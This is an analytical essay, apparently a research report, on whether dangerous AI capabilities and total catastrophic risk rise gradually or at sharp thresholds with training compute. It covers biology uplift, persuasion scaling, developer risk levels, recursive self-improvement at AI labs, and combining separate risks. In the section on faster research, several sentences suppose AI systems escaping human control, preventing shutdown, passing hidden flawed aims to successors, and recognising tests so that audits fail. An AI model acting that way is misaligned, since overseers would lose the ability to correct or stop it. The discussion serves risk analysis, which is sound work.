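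The trial was too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned on 19% of the group without AI completing the core tasks, but only about a third as many did. With so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 5% to 10%.

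It also tested only models from mid-2025, so it cannot show how fast the danger is rising. Measuring that rate would take similar trials with weaker and stronger models, preferably ones with known training compute. With trials as small as this one, regulators could miss a doubling of the danger from one generation of models to the next. So the lack of a visible jump in biology is much weaker evidence for a gradual rise than a smooth curve would be.

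### Persuasion

Persuasion is the only one of these capabilities that researchers have plotted directly against model scale over a wide range. They measure it by how far people's agreement with a political statement shifts on a 0-to-100 scale, compared with a control group.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write short messages on American political issues and showed them to almost 26,000 people. Each tenfold increase in a model's parameters added about 2.9 points to the messages' persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as sharply diminishing returns, because each additional point requires a larger increase in size than the one before. The relationship is a straight line when size is plotted on a logarithmic scale, as on the horizontal axis of the risk curve, and curves with bends fitted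 the data no better.

Larger models were more persuasive mainly because they more reliably wrote coherent messages that argued for the right position. The best models already did this perfectly, so Hackenburg and colleagues expected further scaling to make written messages only slightly more persuasive. But models soon became more persuasive by holding conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a message written by the same model.

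Those experiments involved almost 77,000 people in the UK and models with estimated training compute from 7 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the persuasive effect by 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 2.1. At that rate, doubling GPT-4.5's effect of 10.5 points would take more than a million times as much compute. The trend was clearest among open models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way. Among models that developers had post-trained with their own methods, the researchers found no reliable relationship between compute and persuasion.

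| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Average change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.1 |

A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP on training compute would have banned GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 but allowed the most persuasive model in the table. Compared directly, the two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 points, slightly more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9. That matched the older GPT-4o, which was trained with about 50 times as much compute, by estimate.

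AI has since become more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the other groups by more. Canvassers from a UK fundraising firm also competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. The model raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

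The models' advantage over experts came largely from speed, so overtaking them need not mean crossing a threshold. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, they did no better than coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted its effect, whether or not the claims were true. A fast model can supply many claims without being exceptionally intelligent, which helps explain why training compute has so little influence on persuasion.

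The change in participants' attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months. The difference in donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. That depends on who deploys the models and how widely, which a limit on training compute does not directly control.

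### What "High" and "Critical" mean

Developers assign models to levels of dangerous capability, which can make a continuous rise look like a series of jumps. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, a model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. A model is High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help to make a known biological threat, and High in cyber attack if it could automate complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

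OpenAI based these levels on the harm a model could do, so a model can move from one level to the next without a jump in ability. "Meaningful" help and "reasonably" well-defended targets each cover a range, and someone has to decide where in that range the line falls. In this respect, the levels are like the risk tolerances that determine where danger begins on a gradual curve.

Developers have also applied a risk level before knowing whether a model had reached it. In August 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards that May for a similar reason. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants who could use both models (GPT-5 only partway through) completed the core tasks no more often than the group without AI. A new level can therefore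 mean that the developer is no longer confident the model is below the threshold, even if its abilities have improved only a little.

A threshold on a continuous scale can still fall where harm rises suddenly. A model that completes 16 of 32 steps in a network attack needs a skilled person to do the rest. Once a model can complete all 32 without that help, many more people could use it, and a single attacker could run many copies at once. OpenAI tries to identify that change with its criterion of automating complete operations. But a model that can complete an attack on an undefended network may fail against one with active defenders, so the change is likely to come at different times for different targets.

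To show whether a level marks a jump in capability, developers would have to publish results on the same test for several models above and below it, along with details of each model's training compute and post-training.

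## Could AI that speeds up AI research create a true threshold?

Automated AI research differs from the other dangerous capabilities because it affects how fast all of them improve. A better model can help build a better successor, which can then help build the next. If this feedback is weak, each improvement contributes less than the one before and the effect dies away, but if it is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even when nobody adds chips or staff. This shift from a fading effect to sustained acceleration is the best theoretical reason to expect a true threshold.

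People usually call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what the term covers. According to a research note from METR (2026), some writers use it for any feedback in which a model's abilities help improve models. Others require growth faster than exponential, or AI that works without people. The economist Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors avoid the term in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and ask when acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power. Full automation would not guarantee this, because ideas could become harder to find faster than machines got better at finding them. The mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion was therefore too strong.

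### The feedback model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, reduce the question to a single number, *r*, which is how many times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software quality means how much AI developers can achieve with a fixed amount of computing power.

Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software quality also doubles the research that the same chips can do each month. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of quality takes about 1.78 times as much effort as the one before. But the improved AI works twice as fast, so the doubling takes only 0.89 times as long, and the growth rate rises by about 12%. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much effort, and the growth rate falls by about 16%. Each doubling of quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1−1/*r*), so the rate stays constant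 if *r* is exactly 1. After ten doublings, the rate is 3.2 times the original if *r* is 1.2 and 0.18 times if *r* is 0.8.

The table shows how many times better the software would be than at the start if the first doubling took four months.

| Time since the start | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.95 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.05 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 year | 6.0 | 7.4 | 8 | 8.6 | 11 |
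| 2 years | 21 | 46 | 64 | 95 | 590 |
| 30 months | 34 | 110 | 180 | 350 | 28,000 |

With *r* at 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after about 37 months. Some physical limit would prevent that, but the long-run difference between the two sides of the threshold is still very large.

After six months, the columns range only from 2.7 to 2.9. Epoch AI's estimate of how fast AI becomes more efficient runs from 2 to 50 times a year, so nobody could tell from the first months of data which column was correct.

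The jump at *r* = 1 also exists only in the long run. Raising *r* from 0.95 to 1.05 increases the improvement over one year from 7.4 times to 8.6 times. Crossing the threshold would barely change the risk in that year, and the danger would come later, as the two growth paths diverged.

### How strong is the loop now?

AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and his co-authors use a more general condition. Acceleration sustains itself if

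*r* × *u* × *c* > 1

where *r* is again the return to research, *u* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability, and *c* is the number of points gained when efficiency improves by a factor of about 2.7 (the constant *e*). In Eth and Davidson's case, *u* × *c* equals 1, which leaves their condition that *r* must exceed 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures capability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, where *c* is about 6.5. It sets *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. The threshold for *u* is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each extra point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

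The actual gain was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, so the loop has a little over half the necessary strength.

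Even 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and his co-authors think the staff's figure is very likely an overestimate. Speeding up people's work raises total research effort by a smaller percentage, because research also takes computing power. But a two-year average would not show a recent increase, and they think the effect of each extra point has been growing. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, though they don't rule out that it soon will be.

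The conclusion is also sensitive to *r*, and reasonable inputs put the present loop on either side of the threshold. If efficiency improves tenfold a year (Epoch AI's central estimate) while research effort triples, *r* is about 2.1 and the requirement falls to about 7% a point, which the reported 9% already exceeds. If efficiency improves only 2.5 times a year (an estimate for pretraining at the largest scales), the requirement rises to about 18%. Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower *r*. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months.

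### A doubled pace at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the share of work led by AI doesn't measure how much faster the research goes, since the remaining work may take most of the time.

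Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for the speed of AI progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. Anthropic then let METR spend 11 weeks examining its internal data and interviewing its staff.

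METR concluded in November that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times, which takes other evidence into account and applies to the kinds of task that researchers can easily measure. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and thought AI might account for 80% of it, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted.

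Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. In a reply carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to know exactly how much AI had sped up the company's research, and defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping other developers go faster.

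The public evidence also depends on three models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz concedes that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models fit the steeper line better. Still, the result surprised some informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

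Anthropic has since declared that it has met its threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company based this decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but had plausibly met the threshold already. The dates differ because Anthropic's threshold is a point on a continuous scale of speed, and people can disagree about when the company reached it.

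### Twice as fast is not self-sustaining

A company can double its pace of progress without meeting the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. A tool that gives researchers a one-time speedup also makes them use up the easy ideas sooner, so progress slows again unless the tool keeps improving.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates how much AI must be helping if progress doubles its pace. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, for a combined factor of 24. At double the pace, the combined factor would be 24 × 24, or 576. If training compute still grows fourfold, efficiency must grow by a factor of 144, which makes its exponential growth rate about 2.8 times as high as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

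Research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of experiments doesn't change, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so making research 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Ideas also become harder to find during a year of faster progress, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly tenfold, though she calls it very uncertain. Similarly, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

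Taken at face value, that doubling of productivity is better evidence about the threshold than the doubled pace of progress. Under the assumptions of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, acceleration sustains itself only if productivity doubles within about 4.5 points of capability, or about 2.2 points if labour is only half of research effort, as Cotra assumes. If the internal model scores 6 points more than Mythos 5, even these reports imply that the loop is below the threshold. A lead of 2 points would imply that the loop has passed it. But the figures came from informal polls and interviews. METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey in its February risk report, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work.

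Cotra points out that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of data gives little support for choosing that extrapolation over one in which the speed-up fades, since the two start out nearly the same.

### The need for experiments

The most common reason to doubt a self-sustaining loop is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, and automation can multiply the ideas without directly adding chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and about 10% for final training runs.

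How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace experiments. If the two matter equally and can partly replace each other, as in Cotra's calculation, a hundredfold increase in labour with the same chips makes progress ten times as fast. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, extra labour stops helping once the chips are fully used. Researchers have tried to test which case is more realistic by comparing how AI companies divided their spending as the prices of labour and computing changed, but the results were inconclusive.

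People who expect acceleration can reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments and that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. METR's findings give this reply some support, because Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, and METR saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. A year may also be too short to reach them, since a company can start with a backlog of ideas it already had the chips to test.

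Large training runs might also be a bottleneck. If most of the improvements AI found helped only at large scale, as the switch to transformers mainly did, a ceiling on training compute would weaken the feedback loop.

### The work that AI cannot do

The work still left to people also limits the speed-up. If people do half the work at their old pace and AI does the other half instantly, research goes twice as fast. If AI does 90% of the work, research can go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times as fast. A sudden change is therefore more likely near full automation, because automating the final 10% of the work would speed up research more than automating the first 90%.

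But a tenfold speed-up is already large. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The November assessment suggests that such acceleration has begun. According to CNA, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, but progress had still doubled.

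AI may also speed up one part of development and leave another unchanged, which would produce a temporary spurt. If a training method has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total compute falls by 45%, making the whole method 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that stage needed no compute at all, efficiency would only double. Some components also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

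Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that help pick apples but may only reach the low branches. Agents may quickly make the easy improvements and leave the hard ones to people. A test by METR is consistent with this. It used a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which contributors had achieved a 33-fold speed-up through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each further one-percent speed-up took people about 16 hours, worth $2,500. It gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to improve a record from March 2026, enough by that estimate to pay people for about four such speed-ups. The Decoder reports that AI agents had made only small contributions so far. But contributors had already worked on this problem for a long time, so few easy improvements were left, and the models were older than the ones behind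 Anthropic's acceleration.

OpenAI's Pachocki thinks AI might suddenly become able to make the harder research advances. He considers it plausible that deep learning research will change as abruptly as mathematics did when the company's models began to solve open problems. He expects there could be an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. This would not require automating all of AI development, because pretraining research is only one part of it, but it would improve the base that all the other parts build on.

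The analogy with mathematics is imperfect because a mathematical system can check a proof without training anything, whereas a new pretraining method may work in small runs and fail in large ones. Pachocki acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments, but points out that researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years. His own company, OpenAI, offers weaker evidence of a loop than Anthropic does. In OpenAI's post, he credits automation with only a smaller part of the company's rapid pretraining progress in 2026, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

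### One training run or a whole research system?

A ceiling applies to one training run at a time, but the strength of the loop depends on many other factors too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a whole research system, in which a more capable AI makes later research more productive after a delay. The system's behaviour depends on the length of that delay, how much of the potential gain is lost before the next model, and how quickly further improvement gets harder as capability advances.

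Two companies could therefore have identical models and be on opposite sides of the threshold. One might have enough chips to run thousands of copies as researchers and test their ideas, while the other could run only a few. One might also put each improvement to use within weeks instead of months. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do.

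The same company could also cross the threshold without a larger training run, by buying more inference, improving its post-training, or giving its models more control over experiments. It could also use the revenue from better models to buy more chips, which adds a second loop. In the model of Cunningham and his co-authors, the strengths of the separate loops add up. Their rough figures imply a strength of 0.56 for the research loop, so loops through revenue would have to supply another 0.44 to reach the threshold. Nobody has good estimates of how strong the revenue loops are, and they probably work more slowly than the research loop because data centres take time to build.

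Training compute still matters, because a model too weak to do useful research cannot drive the loop, however many copies a company runs. If methods and the research system stay fixed, there may be a training run size below which no model can push the loop past its threshold. But that size would differ between companies and fall as methods improved. Anthropic's training compute also kept growing, and METR ruled out only faster growth in that compute as the cause of the acceleration.

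Self-sustaining acceleration also poses a problem for a ceiling on training compute, because it is defined as progress that speeds up while training compute stays fixed. Governments might delay the threshold by imposing a ceiling before any model was good enough at research, but acceleration could continue under a ceiling imposed afterwards, unless the new methods needed larger training runs to work.

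### When faster research becomes more dangerous

Faster progress would bring dangerous capabilities sooner, but it might not speed them all up equally. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, acceleration is more likely in work where a computer can quickly check the result, such as programming and mathematics. Carrying out cyberattacks has much in common with such work. Growing a virus takes physical materials and practical skill, so it might not speed up as much.

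Faster progress also leaves less time for safety work. Suppose a developer needs three months to test each new generation of models. In the case above where *r* is 1.2, software quality takes four months to double at first, but the fourth doubling takes only 2.8 months and begins less than a year after the start. If each doubling brings a new generation, the developer must then either wait for its tests to finish or build the next generation using models it has not finished testing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones.

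Loss of human control could cause a second jump, this time in the severity of harm. After most accidents, people can shut down the system, repair the damage and change the design. If AI systems could prevent this, an otherwise temporary mistake might become permanent. Even a small increase in capability could have this effect if it let the systems overcome the last working safeguard.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might make loss of control more likely, because securing AI systems, monitoring them and shaping their behaviour would matter much more if they built their own successors. If the AI doing the research had a hidden flaw in its aims, it might pass the flaw on to its successors, and people would have fewer chances to notice. Pachocki expects AI to help with safety research too, but probably not fast enough to make the full potential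 acceleration in pretraining safe. He also expects current methods of auditing a model's aims to become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests.

Loss of control may not coincide with the point where acceleration becomes self-sustaining. A developer with a very strong feedback loop could still keep control by pausing to test each model. A single capable model might also escape control while people still did most of the research. According to The Indian Express, METR found that human researchers at Anthropic still controlled the research process, with AI mostly assisting them, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

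## What does total risk look like when each capability has its own threshold?

A ceiling on training compute limits every dangerous capability at once, so its effect depends on their combined risk. That total can rise gradually even if each capability has a sharp threshold, because the thresholds can fall at different levels of compute. It can also jump if one severe danger appears suddenly, even if all the others arrive slowly.

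### Combining separate risks

Suppose that *q* is the yearly chance that a capability causes a catastrophe once models fully have it, and that *F* is how far they have it at a given amount of compute, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The chance that this capability causes a catastrophe in a given year is *qF*, and the chance that it doesn't is 1 − *qF*. A year passes safely only if every capability fails to cause one. For *n* capabilities, the total yearly risk when the largest permitted run uses compute *C* is therefore

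*R*(*C*) = 1 − (1 − *q*₁*F*₁(*C*)) × (1 − *q*₂*F*₂(*C*)) × … × (1 − *q*ₙ*F*ₙ(*C*)).

Multiplying the chances like this assumes that the dangers are independent, so that a catastrophe of one kind makes the others neither more nor less likely. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the claim that an AI system is safe, gives a rule for two dangers that doesn't need this assumption:

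P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A | not B)) × (1 − P(B))

If five dangers each have a 2% chance of happening in a given year, the chance that at least one happens is 9.6% if they are independent, 10% if no two can happen in the same year, and only 2% if they always happen together. For small risks, independence therefore gives nearly the highest total possible. Shared causes, such as the same few groups attempting every kind of attack, would lower the total.

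That holds only if the individual risks stay the same, but one danger can raise or lower another. *Safety Cases* points out that developers who catch a failed attempt to cause a catastrophe will probably tighten their controls, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed. By contrast, *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) warns that a family of models might together exceed a risk level that each stays below on its own.

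Total risk depends little on how finely someone divides the dangers. Splitting a 2% danger into two independent 1% dangers gives a total of 1.99%. Deciding which dangers to include is harder. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that people dispute both the structure of catastrophe scenarios and the numbers used in them.

### Three arrangements of five capabilities

The invented cases below each have five capabilities, and show how much the arrangement matters.

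- **Spread:** the thresholds are at 10^25, 10^26, 10^27, 10^28 and 10^29 FLOP, and each capability has a *q* of 2%.
- **Clustered:** each capability again has a *q* of 2%, but all five thresholds are at 10^27.
- **Dominant:** the thresholds are spread out as in the first case, but *q* is 10% for the capability at 10^28 and 0.5% for the other four.

The table shows total yearly risk just past each amount of compute. In the columns marked "gradual", each capability goes from 10% to 90% present over two orders of magnitude of compute, which is within the range that METR's figures on long tasks implied. In the other columns, each capability arrives all at once.

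| Compute (FLOP) | Spread | Spread, gradual | Clustered | Clustered, gradual | Dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10^26 | 4.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10^27 | 5.9% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| 10^28 | 7.8% | 6.8% | 9.6% | 8.7% | 11.3% |
| 10^29 | 9.6% | 8.5% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 11.8% |

In the spread case, total risk rises in five nearly equal steps. When the rises are wide enough to overlap, the steps merge into a ramp that climbs a little under 2 points per order of magnitude, and no one could tell from the ramp alone that it came from five separate dangers.

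In the clustered case, risk rises from zero to 9.6% at 10^27. A threshold this sharp requires all five capabilities to arrive at the same level of compute, and each to arrive abruptly. If they each rise gradually around 10^27 instead, even the steepest half order of magnitude contains little more than a quarter of the total increase.

In the dominant case, four of the five capabilities add little to total risk. Risk rises slowly to 1.5%, then jumps to 11.3% at 10^28. Three people who tolerate yearly risks of up to 3%, 5% and 7% would all say that unacceptable danger begins at 10^28. In the spread case, they would say it begins at 10^26, 10^27 and 10^28 respectively.

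The case where thresholds are spread out resembles the theory of Michaud and colleagues, in which models learn many small skills one at a time and loss falls smoothly as a result. But models in that theory learn the most useful skills first, while dangers need not appear in order of size, so the largest could come last.

### Do improvements arrive together?

The best evidence for clustering is that models good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs, and still 0.68 when the two benchmarks came from different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor, in effect one number for each model, accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

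Dangerous knowledge follows the same pattern. *Safetywashing* (2024) measured it with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. Models' knowledge correlated with their general capability at 0.88 in biology, 0.81 in chemistry and 0.86 in cybersecurity. The correlations with training compute were similar, at 0.91, 0.83 and 0.86. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and, as *The LLM Mirage* (2026) points out, the questions mainly test knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a procedure.

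However, even a perfect correlation would not put the thresholds in the same place. Children who are good at addition tend to be good at calculus later, but they don't learn both in the same year. The capability scale of Ho and colleagues makes this precise. It gives each model one capability number, *C*, and each benchmark its own difficulty, *D*, and predicts the score with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

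Here α determines how steeply the score rises. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Scores on all the benchmarks depend on the same underlying capability, but each benchmark has its own 50% point.

Those points can be very far apart. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, at zero, and estimated that some newer benchmarks are above 2.65, GPT-5's capability on the same scale. By their average estimate, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability if methods stay fixed. The difficulties therefore span almost seven orders of magnitude of compute. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, but even half that range would be far wider than a sharp threshold.

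By the same figures, half an order of magnitude of compute adds about 0.19 units of capability. For total risk to have a sharp threshold, the thresholds for all the important dangerous capabilities would have to fall within roughly that range. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, so they would have to pass them all within about four months. That could happen, but a general factor gives no particular reason to expect it.

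The general factor may also be weaker than it looks, because newer models are better at almost everything. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, on 12 benchmarks. The leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. Removing the trend with release date reduced this to 59.6%, although the margin of error included no reduction. Using several factors instead of one average score slightly improved predictions of a benchmark left out of the analysis. For the benchmarks that imitate paid work, the share of variation explained rose from 77% to 81%, but the advantage disappeared with some statistical methods.

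*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a larger change over time. On four benchmarks, the leading component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. A second component seemed to separate models good at long chains of reasoning from models good at recalling many facts. But the later group contained only four models, and Krakauer urges caution because the samples are small. A strong general factor is still present in Zhu's larger and newer sample, at least when the models come from different dates.

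Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance everywhere, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models get better at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay for each. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. The article finds weak evidence for the contingent explanation in Anthropic's models, which have been better at carrying out tasks on a computer than their general scores predict, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics.

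In a contingent world, developers' choices would largely determine the order of the thresholds. If a company spent heavily on programming data, its models might reach a dangerous level in cyber attack long before they reached one in biology. Another company's models might do the reverse. Each company's models would then reach the thresholds at different points, and those points would differ between companies.

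Physical obstacles spread the dangers across a wider range of compute. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict success in a laboratory. Models could reach expert level on biology and cyber questions at the same amount of compute, yet become dangerous in cyber attacks at a much smaller scale than in biology.

### When several dangers wait for the same ability

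Fault trees offer a better argument for clustering than the general factor does. Engineers often use these diagrams to analyse which combinations of events could lead to a disaster. An OR gate means that any one of several events is enough, while an AND gate means that all of them must happen. The formula for total risk is a large OR gate, because any one of the capabilities can cause a catastrophe. But each catastrophe may require several abilities, joined by an AND gate.

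If many of these AND gates require the same missing ability, separate dangers can arrive together. Suppose models gain the specialised skills for the five dangers in the spread case at 10^25 to 10^29 FLOP, but none of the dangers is serious until models can also work for weeks without help, which takes 10^28. Risk then stays near zero until 10^28, jumps to 7.8% as four dangers appear at once, and reaches 9.6% at 10^29. Tests of the specialised skills would show steady progress throughout.

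The ability to work for long periods could plausibly make several risks jump together, since it would help with attacks on networks, escape from human control and research on better models. However, different attacks need different amounts of this ability, so total risk would rise more gradually. A criminal who can guide a model through each stage of an attack may need a model with hardly any of it, while a model acting alone against well-defended targets may need a great deal. Automated AI research could also bring dangers closer together in time, by taking models past several thresholds before anyone had responded to the earlier ones.

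Of the three invented cases, the spread case therefore seems the most realistic, though with some steps much larger than others. This fits the measured capabilities better than the clustered case does, since cyber attack capability has risen steeply and persuasion slowly. But those measurements cover few of the possible dangers, and if several dangerous capabilities depended on one ability that models lack, the dependence would be hard to detect before models gained that ability.

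### When one danger outweighs the rest

The dominant case depends on one capability being far more dangerous than the others, which is quite plausible because catastrophes differ so much in size. The formula for total risk doesn't reflect this, since it counts any event above some level of severity as one catastrophe. If four capabilities each carry a 2% yearly chance of killing a million people, adding a fifth with a 0.1% yearly chance of killing everyone raises the yearly chance of catastrophe only from 7.8% to 7.9%.

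The same step is very large when measured by expected deaths. The first four capabilities together account for 4 × 0.02 × 1 million, or 80,000 expected deaths a year. With a world population of about 8 billion, the fifth adds 8 million, a hundred times as many. Counting the loss of all future generations would make the difference even larger.

So whether the curve has a sharp threshold can depend on what its vertical axis measures. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit on risk can consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity. For example, a government could accept a 1% yearly risk of a disaster that kills a million people, but only a far smaller risk of extinction. It would then have to watch two risk curves, and the extinction curve might depend on a single capability.

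The shape of the total risk curve depends on how likely each capability is to cause extinction, which is the number people know least about. Researchers can run a cyber test hundreds of times, but nobody can observe how often a given capability causes extinction. Two people can accept the same capability tests and still draw different curves if one puts the yearly risk from loss of control at 10% and the other at 0.1%. The capability behind that risk may create a practical threshold on the first person's curve but only a small step on the second's.

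Experience would narrow this disagreement very slowly. It would take about 150 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that a constant yearly risk is below 2%. Estimates of *q* therefore have to come mostly from expert judgement and from studying the steps that lead to harm.

### Defences and the number of users

Total risk can change a great deal while training compute stays the same. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break down the risk of a given kind of attack into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They first estimate these for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then judge how each factor would change if a model reached a certain score on a benchmark or other test.

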